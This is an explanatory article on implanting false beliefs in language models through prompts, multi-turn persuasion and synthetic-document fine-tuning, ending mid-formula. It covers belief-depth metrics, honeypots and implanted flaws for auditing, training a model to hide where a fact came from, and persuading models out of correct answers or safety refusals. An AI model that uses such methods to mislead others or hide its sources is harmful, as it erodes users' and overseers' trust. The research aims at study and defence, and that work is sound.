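# How deeply language models hold beliefs installed by conversation and by fine-tuning

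## Beliefs held in the context and beliefs held in the weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. In its first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns to do this from an enormous body of writing and picks up a great deal of information about the world. If asked at what temperature to bake a cake, an ordinary chat model will probably answer 350°F. Someone can make the model answer 450°F instead, either by giving it text that presents 450°F as the standard temperature or by training it further on documents in which everybody bakes at 450°F. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to find out whether the two resulting models hold the false claim equally firmly, and what "holding" a claim could mean for such a program.

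Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while conversation changes only its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The context window holds everything the model can take into account while it writes a reply, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any loaded files or web pages. It usually begins with a system prompt, in which an application's developer sets out how the model should behave and what it should assume. As the model processes its context, each layer computes a further set of numbers, called activations. These depend on both the weights and the context, so a change to either can affect them.

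### The two changes in symbols

Write $x$ for a question and $y$ for a possible response. A language model does not store a single answer to $x$. It assigns a probability to every possible $y$, written $p(y \mid x)$, and its reply is a draw from that distribution. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a shift of belief in these terms. The model first answers $x$ with nothing else in view, then some text $c$ builds up in its context, and the shift is the change

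$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \rightarrow p(y \mid x, c),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the empty context. In the cake example $c$ might be a system prompt to the effect that professional bakers use 450°F, and the probability of the response "450°F" goes from very low to very high.

The weights do not appear in that expression because they do not change. To describe fine-tuning one has to bring them in. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the weights after training, the change is

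$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \rightarrow p_{\theta'}(y \mid x).$$

The question is the same on both sides and so is the context. Only the function from questions to answers has changed.

Removing $c$ completely undoes the change it made, because the weights stayed the same. A person may forget an argument and keep its conclusion, but a model with fixed weights cannot. This limits a check that some persuasion researchers use. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), an automated pipeline argues GPT-4o-mini out of a correct answer over several turns, then repeats the original question without the persuasion context to verify "genuine belief change". If nothing from the conversation carries over, the model's distribution over answers is the same as it was at the start, and a different answer reflects only random sampling. If the answer reliably stays changed, some part of the conversation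 must still be in the context. The check may well distinguish a model that echoed the last message from one whose later answers also changed, but it cannot detect a change that persists after $c$ is removed.

In practice, the same context $c$ often recurs across conversations. Every conversation in a given product opens with the same system prompt, and Geng and colleagues cite memory features, which carry text from one session to the next, as one reason context now accumulates without any decision by the user. An in-context belief, which depends on text in the context and leaves the weights unchanged, can last for months of use because software keeps reinserting that text. A belief trained into the weights doesn't need to be reinserted and is present in every conversation with that copy of the model, including conversations on unrelated subjects.

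Some beliefs depend on both the weights and the context. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact in a special tag before it. They wanted a single model that would treat any new fact in the tag as something it already knew. The result has the form $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x, c)$. Training changed the weights by teaching the model a way of reading $c$, and the particular belief is meant to disappear when the tag is removed. To achieve this, they chose a learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) at which belief in the false fact, without the tag, stayed at the level of the model before fine-tuning.

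### Why one answer settles little

The two routes can be impossible to tell apart from the answer to a single question, because "450°F" reads the same whether it came from $c$ or from $\theta'$. The difference should appear once more text arrives. Suppose the user objects that every cookbook gives 350°F, and call this objection $d$. A prompted model, meaning the unmodified model with a system prompt written to make it accept the claim, now answers according to $p_\theta(y \mid x, c, d)$. The prompt and the objection are both in the context and push the answer in opposite directions. The weights, which pre-training shaped around 350°F, push it the same way as the objection.

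In synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF), one model writes many articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treat the claim as true, and the target model trains on them. The resulting SDF model answers according to $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x, d)$. Its context contains the objection but no text supporting the implanted claim (450°F), though its weights may favour that claim over the reference claim (350°F) it was meant to replace. A reasonable guess is that the trained belief holds out longer than one held in the context, but fine-tuning might teach a model little more than to produce a certain sentence, leaving the older knowledge intact.

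Unlike knowledge from pre-training, an in-context claim also comes from a passage that the model can cite and, if need be, reject. Sutradhar and Roger count a reply that attributes the claim to "the provided facts" as a failure to believe it, even if the reply goes on to use the claim. By that standard, an ordinary prompted model fails nearly every time. The standard is strict, since a person who says "I read that cakes need 450°F" may fully believe it, but it does capture this difference from pre-trained knowledge.

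### What "belief" means for a language model

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers characterise belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state of having some stance or opinion about a proposition. Experiments on whether a model believes a fact, such as a baking temperature, cannot settle whether it has mental states, and the researchers who run them mostly avoid that question by using the word "belief" operationally. When Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact, they mean "that it behaves as if it does". Geng and colleagues record only the model's stated belief, meaning its response to a question about what it thinks, and its behaviour in a task where the choice of a tool implies a stance, as when an assistant books a vegan restaurant. They add that neither need match whatever the model represents internally.

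This usage has a precedent in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), which describes the intentional stance, a strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On Dennett's account, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and successful predictions confirm that the beliefs exist.

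With language models, the predictions tend to succeed in some situations and fail in others. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, describes these models as having a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that one could simply check. A model might write 450°F into a recipe and then flag the same figure as a mistake when a user asks it to proofread. Under an operational definition, there is no hidden fact about which response was sincere, but one can ask how consistent the tendencies are with one another, which is a matter of degree.

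In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure belief depth, which they define as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like a fact the model learned in pre-training. They judge it by three criteria.

Generality concerns whether the model uses the claim in work that touches on it only indirectly. A model that accepts 450°F should write that figure into the code for a smart oven. If the belief generalizes further, the model should also account for hotter ovens wearing out sooner when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness concerns whether the claim survives scrutiny, either from the model itself when it reasons at greater length or from a critic who argues for 350°F over several turns. Internal representation concerns whether the implanted claim produces activations similar to those that true statements produce. Researchers usually test this with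 a truth probe, a simple classifier that they train on activations to separate true statements from false ones.

A model could meet any one of these criteria without believing the claim. If it is only playing along with its instructions, it can still do well on generality, because playing along competently includes acting on the premise. A model trained to repeat one sentence might defend it stubbornly in debate without grasping what follows from it. A sufficiently thorough performance could in principle pass every behavioural test, so Slocum and colleagues look at activations, since a model that only acted as if a claim were true might be expected to represent it differently from claims it believes.

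Slocum and colleagues go somewhat beyond Dennett with their representation test. Dennett describes, without adopting it in its bald form, a realism on which a person's belief that there is milk in the fridge is a particular brain state, so that examining the brain could overrule any amount of behavioural evidence. The representation test relies partly on the same idea, but its results are less authoritative, because Slocum and colleagues grant that quirks in the training documents might make implanted claims look unusual inside the model, and that a detectable difference need not amount to disbelief.

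### Who asked the question, and why

The framework came out of research on knowledge editing, which develops methods for changing particular facts in a trained model without training a new one. One family of methods, mechanistic editing, finds the parts of the network that store a single association and overwrites them, as in the edit "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F → 450°F". According to Slocum and colleagues, earlier evaluations of such edits mainly tested direct recall and simple logical implications.

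That may be enough for correcting an outdated fact. Safety researchers had more demanding uses in mind, and Sutradhar and Roger list several. One is to overwrite a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Another is to set up honeypots, staged situations that draw out misbehaviour and work only if the model believes they are real. A third is to build models with known hidden flaws so that AI auditors can test their methods on them. Any of these uses could fail if the model recites the edited belief but keeps reasoning from what it knew before. Slocum and colleagues therefore distinguish "mere parroting" from deep modification, and they say in a shorter summary of the work that editing must produce "true belief edits" to be useful for safety.

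Persuasion researchers have studied a similar question in conversation. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one model talking another out of a fact, using the notation of knowledge editing: $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, where $s$ is a subject, $r$ a relation, $o$ the true object and $o^*$ the false one. In the cake example, $s$ is cake baking, $r$ is "has the standard temperature", and the persuader tries to move the listener from 350°F to 450°F. The persuader writes a message, and the listener answers the question with that message in its context. The persuader's success rate is the share of facts on which the listener answers $o^*$, and the listener's resistance is one minus that share. Unlike knowledge editing, persuasion leaves the weights unchanged, and a belief counts as updated if the listener gives the false answer while the argument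 is still in its context.

Geng and colleagues also imagine a less deliberate process, in which an assistant's stance on moral issues drifts as its history of conversations with a user grows. They note that users tend to trust such systems more with repeated use. Their experiments included debates and persuasion between models, as well as plain reading, where nobody was trying to change the model's position. They measured the shifts immediately afterwards and left open how long they last. Anyone who relies on such an assistant has good reason to care whether a model that adopts a new view has changed its mind in any sense, or will drop the view at the first objection. The criteria of belief depth offer a way to test this, although they were developed for another purpose.

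Slocum and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model. Prompted and SDF models both used most of the false claims in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often gave the claims up, while the SDF models largely kept them unless a claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The prompted models received a system prompt, the most effective of twenty written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so they had read an assertion but had not been through a persuasive dialogue. The claims were also all about matters of fact. Slocum and colleagues note that safety applications may require normative beliefs, which their experiments did not cover. By contrast, moral dilemmas and political questions made up much of what Geng and colleagues tested.

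## Choosing claims to implant and scoring belief in them

An experiment on implanted belief needs a claim that the model does not already accept. Training a model on documents that say to bake cakes at 350°F would not show that the training implanted a belief, because the model already gave that answer. Researchers therefore choose false claims and pair each with the reference claim it should replace. Slocum and colleagues expected some claims to be much harder to install than others, so they sorted their 24 false claims into four classes by how strongly each conflicts with what the model already knows. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

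| Class | Number of claims | Example | What the model knows against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | Nothing, because the event came after the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of the actual vote |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks with it | Technical knowledge that tells against it on inspection |
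| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Basic science or history |

The grouping is a heuristic, and the egregious class is especially varied. It contains the cake claim, the claim that 2+2 gives different results in different places, and the claim that programmers customarily mark code with the comment "ignore below", which doesn't clearly contradict any basic knowledge. The other classes are so small that one claim that fails outright can lower the class average by 20 points. Sutradhar and Roger kept the same four classes but had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about ten thousand false facts across 31 domains, each with a true counterpart.

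### Why a claim comes with a whole world

Most earlier work on knowledge editing changed isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues instead prepare a universe context for each claim, a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. One of their subtle falsehoods is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context describes a discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study that explains the effect and a hedge fund that used it to improve its predictions.

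This makes the claim more believable and settles questions that a single sentence would leave open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the Earth's year could change length, or some mechanism could preserve it. The law alone doesn't determine which of a model's other beliefs should change. A shared context also keeps separately written training documents from giving conflicting answers.

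The drawback is that the implanted claim becomes several claims. The cake context calls for frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract as well as a 450°F oven, and a model might accept the temperature but reject the butter. For some of their tests, Slocum and colleagues tell the grader to judge a response by its most important parts when minor details conflict with them.

### Measuring how plausible a claim is to the model

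A model may assign a high probability to a claim that people would find absurd. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes experiments on two small Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, in which a truth probe estimated the probability each model assigned to a claim. One of the claims labelled "egregiously false" was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. Before any training on that claim, the probe's estimate for the larger model was 0.85.

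Slocum and colleagues tried two ways of measuring how plausible the model already found each claim before SDF. First, they asked the original model to rate each claim from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). These ratings only weakly predicted how well SDF would implant the claims.

The second measure used multiple-choice questions with two options, one matching the implanted claim and the other the reference claim. Slocum and colleagues recorded the probability that the original model gave to the false option, relative to the true one, and averaged its logarithm. A model may give one false option a probability of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000. Both look like zero on an ordinary scale, but the logarithm preserves the difference, which matters because the model's belief would have to shift much further for it to accept the second claim.

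Slocum and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the implanted belief rate after training from this average. The implanted belief rate is the share of scored responses that side with the implanted claim. The curve rises from near 0 for the least plausible claims and levels off near 1, so it never predicts an impossible rate. It had only one adjustable number, which left little room to tailor it to individual claims. On most of their tests $r^2$ was near 0.6, so the curve accounted for about three-fifths of the variation in belief rate between claims.

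That is a strong relationship for 24 claims, but it predicts a claim's score after training, not how much training changed that score. A claim the model already half accepted will tend to score high afterwards even if training added little, which probably explains some of the fit.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* instead measures how much probabilities shift, and its result seems at first to show the opposite. Among statements that should become more likely once the model accepts the implanted claim, those with the lowest starting probabilities rose the most, with an average rank correlation of −0.67 between starting probability and shift. The paper concludes that extreme confidence does not make a belief stable.

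The figures for the implanted claims suggest that the two results are compatible. In the 8-billion-weight model, the probe's estimate for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, a much larger rise than the dwarf planet claim's, from 0.85 to 0.94, but still to a much lower level. The cake claim also had the lowest estimate in the smaller model, both before and after implanting, although it had the fewest training documents too. The estimate for an implausible claim can therefore rise a lot without the model reliably accepting the claim. Slocum and colleagues also found that such claims were easier to dislodge by challenging the model and easier for some probes to distinguish from true ones.

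### Three ways to ask, and a model to mark the answers

Slocum and colleagues ask about the claims in three formats, which differ in how much of the truth they show the model.

An Open-Ended Belief question asks about the subject, such as how the 2022 Kansas vote turned out, without reminding the model of the reference claim. MCQ (multiple-choice question) Distinguish gives the model two options. For example, it asks for the equation of gravitational attraction and offers the inverse square law and the inverse cube law. Context Comparison gives the model the full false and true universe contexts and asks it to reason about which is more likely. A model that recites 450°F only because nothing has prompted it to think of 350°F could pass the first test and fail the third.

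A multiple-choice answer needs no interpretation. For free text, Slocum and colleagues use a second language model as a judge, with Claude 4 Sonnet doing the job in their tests of generality. The judge receives the two descriptions, labelled Phenomenon 1 and Phenomenon 2, along with the question and the response. It reasons about which description the response fits and then chooses one of them or "ambiguous". If $n_I$ responses side with the implanted claim and $n_R$ with the reference claim, the implanted belief rate is

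$$\frac{n_I}{n_I + n_R}.$$

Ambiguous responses appear nowhere in this fraction.

The judge's instructions differ between tests, which can change a score. Suppose a model estimates a bakery's energy bill without mentioning an oven temperature. In the test of causal implications, which asks about consequences of the claim, the judge generally counts silence about the false claim as a sign that the model accepts the true one, because a model that did not know of a surprising falsehood would not bring it up. In the test built on Fermi estimates, or back-of-the-envelope calculations, the judge must mark the same silence as ambiguous. The same response therefore lowers the measured rate of belief in the false claim in one test and is excluded from the other, so the two scores can differ even if the model behaved the same way in both.

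Some researchers combine several measures into one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), for example, averages three metrics into a "False Fact Alignment" score. A single number makes many training runs easier to compare, but an average of 0.7 could come from three results near 0.7 or from two perfect results and one near zero.

### Answers that count for neither side

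Leaving out ambiguous responses is reasonable, since they are poor evidence for either claim. But it can mislead when the models being compared avoid answering at different rates. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the original model declined to answer about 50% of open-ended questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, saying that the event fell after the cutoff, while the fine-tuned model declined about 20%. Each model's score covers only the questions it answered.

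An invented example shows what this can hide. Researchers put 100 questions about a recent event to a model before and after fine-tuning.

| Invented example | Declines | Sides with false claim | Sides with true claim | Implanted belief rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30/50 = 60% |
| After fine-tuning | 20 | 48 | 32 | 48/80 = 60% |

The rate has not changed, yet the model now asserts the falsehood 48 times instead of 30. Dividing by all 100 questions would show a rise from 30% to 48%, but it would also count "I don't know" as disagreement. Reporting the share of discarded answers next to the rate would let a reader calculate both percentages. The same problem can arise when someone argues with a model. If its answers become vague, they are discarded, and the rate may stay high although the model has largely stopped asserting the claim.

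Claims about events after the cutoff also start from a high baseline. Slocum and colleagues based them on surprising news events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false claim was often that the event had not happened. A model with no information about December 2024 might well guess that Assad was still in power, and the judge would score that guess as agreement with the implanted claim. A score of 80% on such a claim could therefore reflect much less implanted belief than 80% on the inverse cube law, and only the rise over the original model's score is informative.

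Sutradhar and Roger count a response as a failure if it names the prompt as its source. Under this rule, their original model scored only 0.09 on simple questions about a false fact in its prompt. The rule also makes events after the cutoff the hardest class to install. The model knows nothing that contradicts these events, which should make them easy to install, but for the same reason it tends to attribute them to the text it was given. On these claims, even the models they had trained to absorb facts from a prompt did worse than ordinary SDF.

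### Honey, and a model told to pretend

The researcher who described language models as having belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs also independently replicated SDF. The implanted claim was that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, when in fact the sugar helps preserve it. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 10,000 documents that mentioned the claim, and the researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on them three times over. The tests were an open-ended question, a side-by-side comparison of the two versions of the claim, and multiple-choice questions with and without the correct answer among the options.

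The original model scored close to 0% on nearly all of these, so honey is a cleaner test case than a claim the model might have guessed. After training, scores ranged from roughly 50% to 80%, not far from earlier results for egregious falsehoods. The replication supports the basic finding that SDF can make a model answer in line with a claim it previously rejected.

The researcher then tried to get the same scores without any training. Stating the claim in a system prompt barely raised scores except on the easiest multiple-choice questions. When the researcher added ten examples of answers that went along with absurd premises, such as the Pacific Ocean being smaller than Lake Superior, the model beat the fine-tuned one on all four tests. When instructed to pretend that the claim was true, the model scored 100% on every test.

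A model following an instruction to pretend presumably does not believe the claim, so on this argument its perfect score is evidence against the tests. Whether a model "believes" that honey spoils depends on which tendencies the researcher chose to measure. The tests may still work well when no one has told the model to pretend, and the researcher accepts this for models in ordinary use. The worry is about research that tries many ways of implanting beliefs and keeps whichever scores best. Models sometimes treat a flat statement of something implausible as a cue to play along, so a method that merely provided such a cue could get the best score.

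*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check whether SDF has worked with essentially the same methods they would use to find out whether any model holds a belief. Training a claim into a model therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of determining whether the model believes it, and researchers have to check each claim separately.

Slocum and colleagues tested their own pretending model. It did well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish but poorly when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, which they take as a sign that SDF models are not simply pretending. In the honey replication, however, the pretending model still scored close to 100% after a warning that it had just been fine-tuned on something false. The wording of the warnings may explain the difference, since Slocum and colleagues also told the model to answer from what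 it actually believed. If so, the results of this control depend heavily on how the warning is worded.

The honey researcher also looked for a test that a pretending model would fail, reasoning that a model might stop pretending if continuing could hurt someone. The researcher used a new claim, that bleach makes an effective sports drink, and wrote questions from imaginary users who were about to drink it undiluted. No version of the model endorsed the plan often. The pretending model did so the most, 20% of the time. The fine-tuned model had also scored low on ordinary questions about the claim. The researcher thought the most likely reason was too little training, while a commenter suspected that some of the documents never clearly stated the claim or later contradicted it.

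## Installing a belief by prompt or conversation

The honey replication showed that results depend heavily on how the prompt is written. To compare context with training fairly, researchers therefore need to put some effort into the prompt, which can range from a single sentence to a long argument.

### Prompts written to convince

Slocum and colleagues asked for system prompts that were as convincing as possible and chose the one of twenty that scored best on Context Comparison. That test had already set the chosen prompt against a full statement of the truth, so careless prompting probably doesn't explain why prompted models later gave up claims. The chosen prompt's Context Comparison score is slightly inflated, because the best of twenty noisy results is usually due partly to luck.

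They also tried many-shot prompting, which fills the context with examples of the desired behaviour. They put the universe context in the system prompt and followed it with twenty invented exchanges between a user and an assistant. In eight of these, the assistant answered a question about the implanted claim as if the claim were true. In the other twelve, it answered unrelated questions correctly, which was meant to keep the model truthful on other subjects. The simplest variant used only the universe context in the system prompt.

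The best of the twenty written prompts was the most effective, followed by many-shot prompting and then the pasted universe context. Many-shot prompting was still less effective than SDF, especially on egregious claims. The twelve truthful answers may have weakened its effect. In the honey replication, all ten examples showed an assistant accepting a falsehood, which presumably makes a model more likely to accept the target claim, but also any other falsehood a user mentions.

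Adding a prompt to training does not always strengthen a belief. When Slocum and colleagues also gave their SDF models the system prompt, belief rates rose slightly for subtle claims and for events before the knowledge cutoff, but fell significantly for egregious claims. Perhaps arguing hard for an outlandish claim in a prompt also signals that the claim is disputed.

Sutradhar and Roger kept the prompt simple and trained the model instead. Training Qwen3-8B on tagged documents about 100 false facts raised its belief rate from 0.09 to 0.65 on simple questions about facts it had never seen. With 10,000 training facts, the rate reached 0.86. The documents also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat tagged content as false.

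Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the system prompt, even in its reasoning. This raised belief rates further, but the training rewarded almost the same behaviour that those rates measure. They acknowledge that a high score after such training may show only that the model has learned not to mention its source.

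### The wording of a single sentence

Most people who give a model a false claim do so in passing, in an ordinary message. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how much the phrasing matters. They paired each of 3,462 facts with a false alternative and expressed the falsehood in 19 ways, from a plain assertion to sarcasm. For example, after reading that London is the capital of France, the model was asked separately whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. They counted the model as following the context only if it answered no for Paris and yes for London. They excluded facts the model did not know beforehand from the analysis.

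The context-following rate has the same form as the implanted belief rate. It compares answers that follow the false context with answers that follow the model's memory, and excludes inconsistent pairs of answers.

Across 16 models, six wordings ranked significantly higher than chance: child-directed speech, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Counterfactuals, hedged statements, questions and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes...") ranked significantly lower.

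The success of suppositions raises doubt about whether the measure captures belief. "Suppose London is the capital of France" is an instruction to reason from a premise, so a model could reasonably answer yes to the question about London while still believing that the capital is Paris. Commands may work partly for the same reason. The ranking seems to reflect how clearly a sentence signals that the model should adopt the claim for the present conversation, which may differ from how much the sentence changes what the model believes.

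Du and colleagues also found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false context less than smaller ones. They speculate that larger models store more knowledge and so have stronger priors. Instruction-tuned models mostly followed the false context less than their pre-trained versions, although the tuned Qwen3-8B followed it more.

### Ten rounds of argument

In a conversation, a persuader can answer objections and try again. Geng and colleagues paired models from different companies and had them discuss 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that a model might either fulfil or refuse as harmful. They ran each pairing three times. In the debates each model took a side and could argue as it liked. In the persuasion experiments only one model tried to change the other's position, over ten rounds, using one of five techniques that the researchers had borrowed from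 political science:

- Information gives the listener relevant facts.
- Norms appeal to what most people think, or to what others would disapprove of.
- Values present the position as one that fits values the listener already holds.
- Empathy asks the listener to take the perspective of the people affected.
- Elite cues cite support from high-status members of a group.

Before and after the discussion, the researchers asked the model to choose between two opposing statements. They also gave it a task in which its actions implied a position, and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged which one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the stated belief or the behaviour shifted.

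| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Information: stated belief | Information: behaviour | Stated belief across all five techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 60.8–72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 15.1–29.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 22.8–24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 37.8–42.2 |

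The persuasion rates in Geng and colleagues' main results, including 72.7% for GPT-5, are for the information technique. Only GPT-5 clearly shifted more under persuasion than in debate, although Geng and colleagues conclude that persuasion techniques produce larger shifts. DeepSeek V3.1 shifted more in open debate than under any of the five persuasion techniques, and GPT-OSS-120B shifted about equally under persuasion and in debate.

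These percentages do not measure how easily GPT-5 can be argued out of any given opinion. The researchers chose safety queries on which one model complied and the other refused, and such borderline cases are probably easier to shift than settled views. Some of the changes may also have been towards caution. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety queries, and according to Geng and colleagues this made it more likely to persuade its partner that a request was harmful. Since a model's replies vary randomly, a few answers might also have changed without any discussion.

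To capture smaller movements, Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. If the rating went from $y_{\text{init}}$ to $y_{\text{post}}$, they recorded

$$s\,(y_{\text{post}} - y_{\text{init}}), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y_{\text{init}} < 50 \\ -1 & \text{if } y_{\text{init}} > 50. \end{cases}$$

A model that moves from 20 to 55 scores +35, and one that moves from 80 to 90 scores −10 because the argument strengthened its original view. In debate, GPT-5 moved by 29.2 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4 by 19.1. The most effective technique for GPT-5 depends on the measure. Information reversed more of its answers than any other technique, but the appeal to values moved it furthest on this scale, by 35.6 points.

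The researchers then varied the number of rounds from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using information and empathy. Stated beliefs shifted early and then changed little, while behaviour kept shifting throughout the conversation. A model that has just conceded a point may therefore not act on it yet. The choice of technique significantly affected what the two models stated but had no detectable effect on their behaviour. The analysis covered only two models, so this null result is weak evidence, but stated beliefs and behaviour differed throughout the data. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, changed its behaviour more often than its stated view.

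Models' stated beliefs also shifted when nobody was arguing with them. Geng and colleagues had six models read political books and other writings of up to 80,000 words, then asked them 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Answers shifted in 27.2% of cases for Grok 4, 18.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.5% for GPT-5, generally towards the politics of the text. The rates were lower when the models did their own web research, at 10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5. They may have read less in that setting, because they tended to collect short excerpts and summaries.

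To find out which parts of a text were responsible, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a small subset of conservative texts and questions, 90% of Grok 4's answers shifted after it read the full text, and the same share shifted with 200 such sentences blanked out. They infer that the overall framing matters more than particular information. However, ten of the most relevant sentences alone still shifted 77% of the answers. For Grok 4, at least, either the relevant sentences or the remaining text seems to have been nearly enough to produce the full effect.

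GPT-5, Grok 4 and the other models in these experiments all date from 2025, and they appear to be the newest frontier models with published shift rates of this kind.

### Arguing models out of correct answers

Moral and political questions often have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its answer to one has not necessarily made a mistake. Experiments with factual misinformation have a clearer standard because the correct answer is known. In an early experiment of this type, *The Earth is Flat because...* (2024), Xu and colleagues used repeated rhetorical appeals to persuade models of falsehoods, including that the Earth is flat.

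Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, rebuilt that experiment and extended it to six models. This is the pipeline described earlier that persuaded GPT-4o-mini to abandon correct answers. It uses 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a social media post is hateful. GPT-4o writes up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers ask the model the original question separately and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They leave this check out of the conversation so that it cannot influence later turns. The check also detects when a model's answer has changed even though its reply rejects the argument. After the fourth message, the researchers run a final, explicit check.

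*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* defines robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly at first but incorrectly by the fourth message. Without any extra tactics, average robustness across the three subjects was 3.5% for Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, and 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini. 82.5% of Llama's changes came right after the first message. Answers to medical questions were the easiest to overturn.

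Model size did not reliably predict resistance. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted more than the 72-billion version, averaging 49.3% against 32.5%. This differs from the tendency Du and colleagues found with single sentences. A larger model may resist a bare assertion better because it knows more, but it may also follow an argument better and so be more easily persuaded by one. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that more extensive alignment training could make larger models more agreeable.

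Extra tactics sometimes backfired. A note attributing the message to someone in authority raised Mistral 7B's robustness on factual questions from 8.9% to 27.4%. A system prompt that gave GPT-4o-mini low self-esteem lowered its robustness by 19.2 points on average, more than any other addition.

Huang and colleagues also expected that asking a model to state its confidence would help it hold its position, as it does in people. But when they asked for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen models mostly became easier to persuade, while Llama 3.2-3B often became harder to persuade, as did Mistral 7B on factual and medical questions. When a model eventually changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually been falling for several turns, so the scores may be more useful for predicting a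 change than for preventing one.

Finally, the researchers tried to make models resist persuasion. For each model, they collected questions on which it had given in, trained it on 400 of them with responses that identified the persuasive tactic, and tested it on another 100. They compared this training with using only a system prompt that instructed the model to keep its correct answers despite persuasive arguments.

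| Model | Robustness with no defence (%) | With the instruction (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

The instruction tripled Llama 3.3-70B's robustness, while training made almost no difference. For GPT-4o-mini, the instruction worked nearly as well as training. The instruction gave only a rule for handling arguments and no information about the disputed questions, so the model must still have been able to find the correct answers it had been giving up. Much of its original yielding therefore seems to have been deference to the other speaker.

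### Context as evidence against a prior

One account of why context works treats it as evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational observer combines an initial degree of belief, called a prior, with new evidence. They apply it to a concept $c$, such as a certain personality, that competes with its absence $c'$. The odds on $c$ are its probability divided by the probability of $c'$. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule becomes addition:

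$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior. The second measures how much better $c$ explains the context $x$ than $c'$ does.

Suppose the context contains $N$ examples of an assistant behaving as $c$ would. If every example counted equally, the second term would grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier experiments had found that extra examples add less and less, so Bigelow and colleagues replace $N$ with $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the returns diminish. Their full formula is

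$$\log o(c \mid x) = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log o(c \mid x)}}.$$

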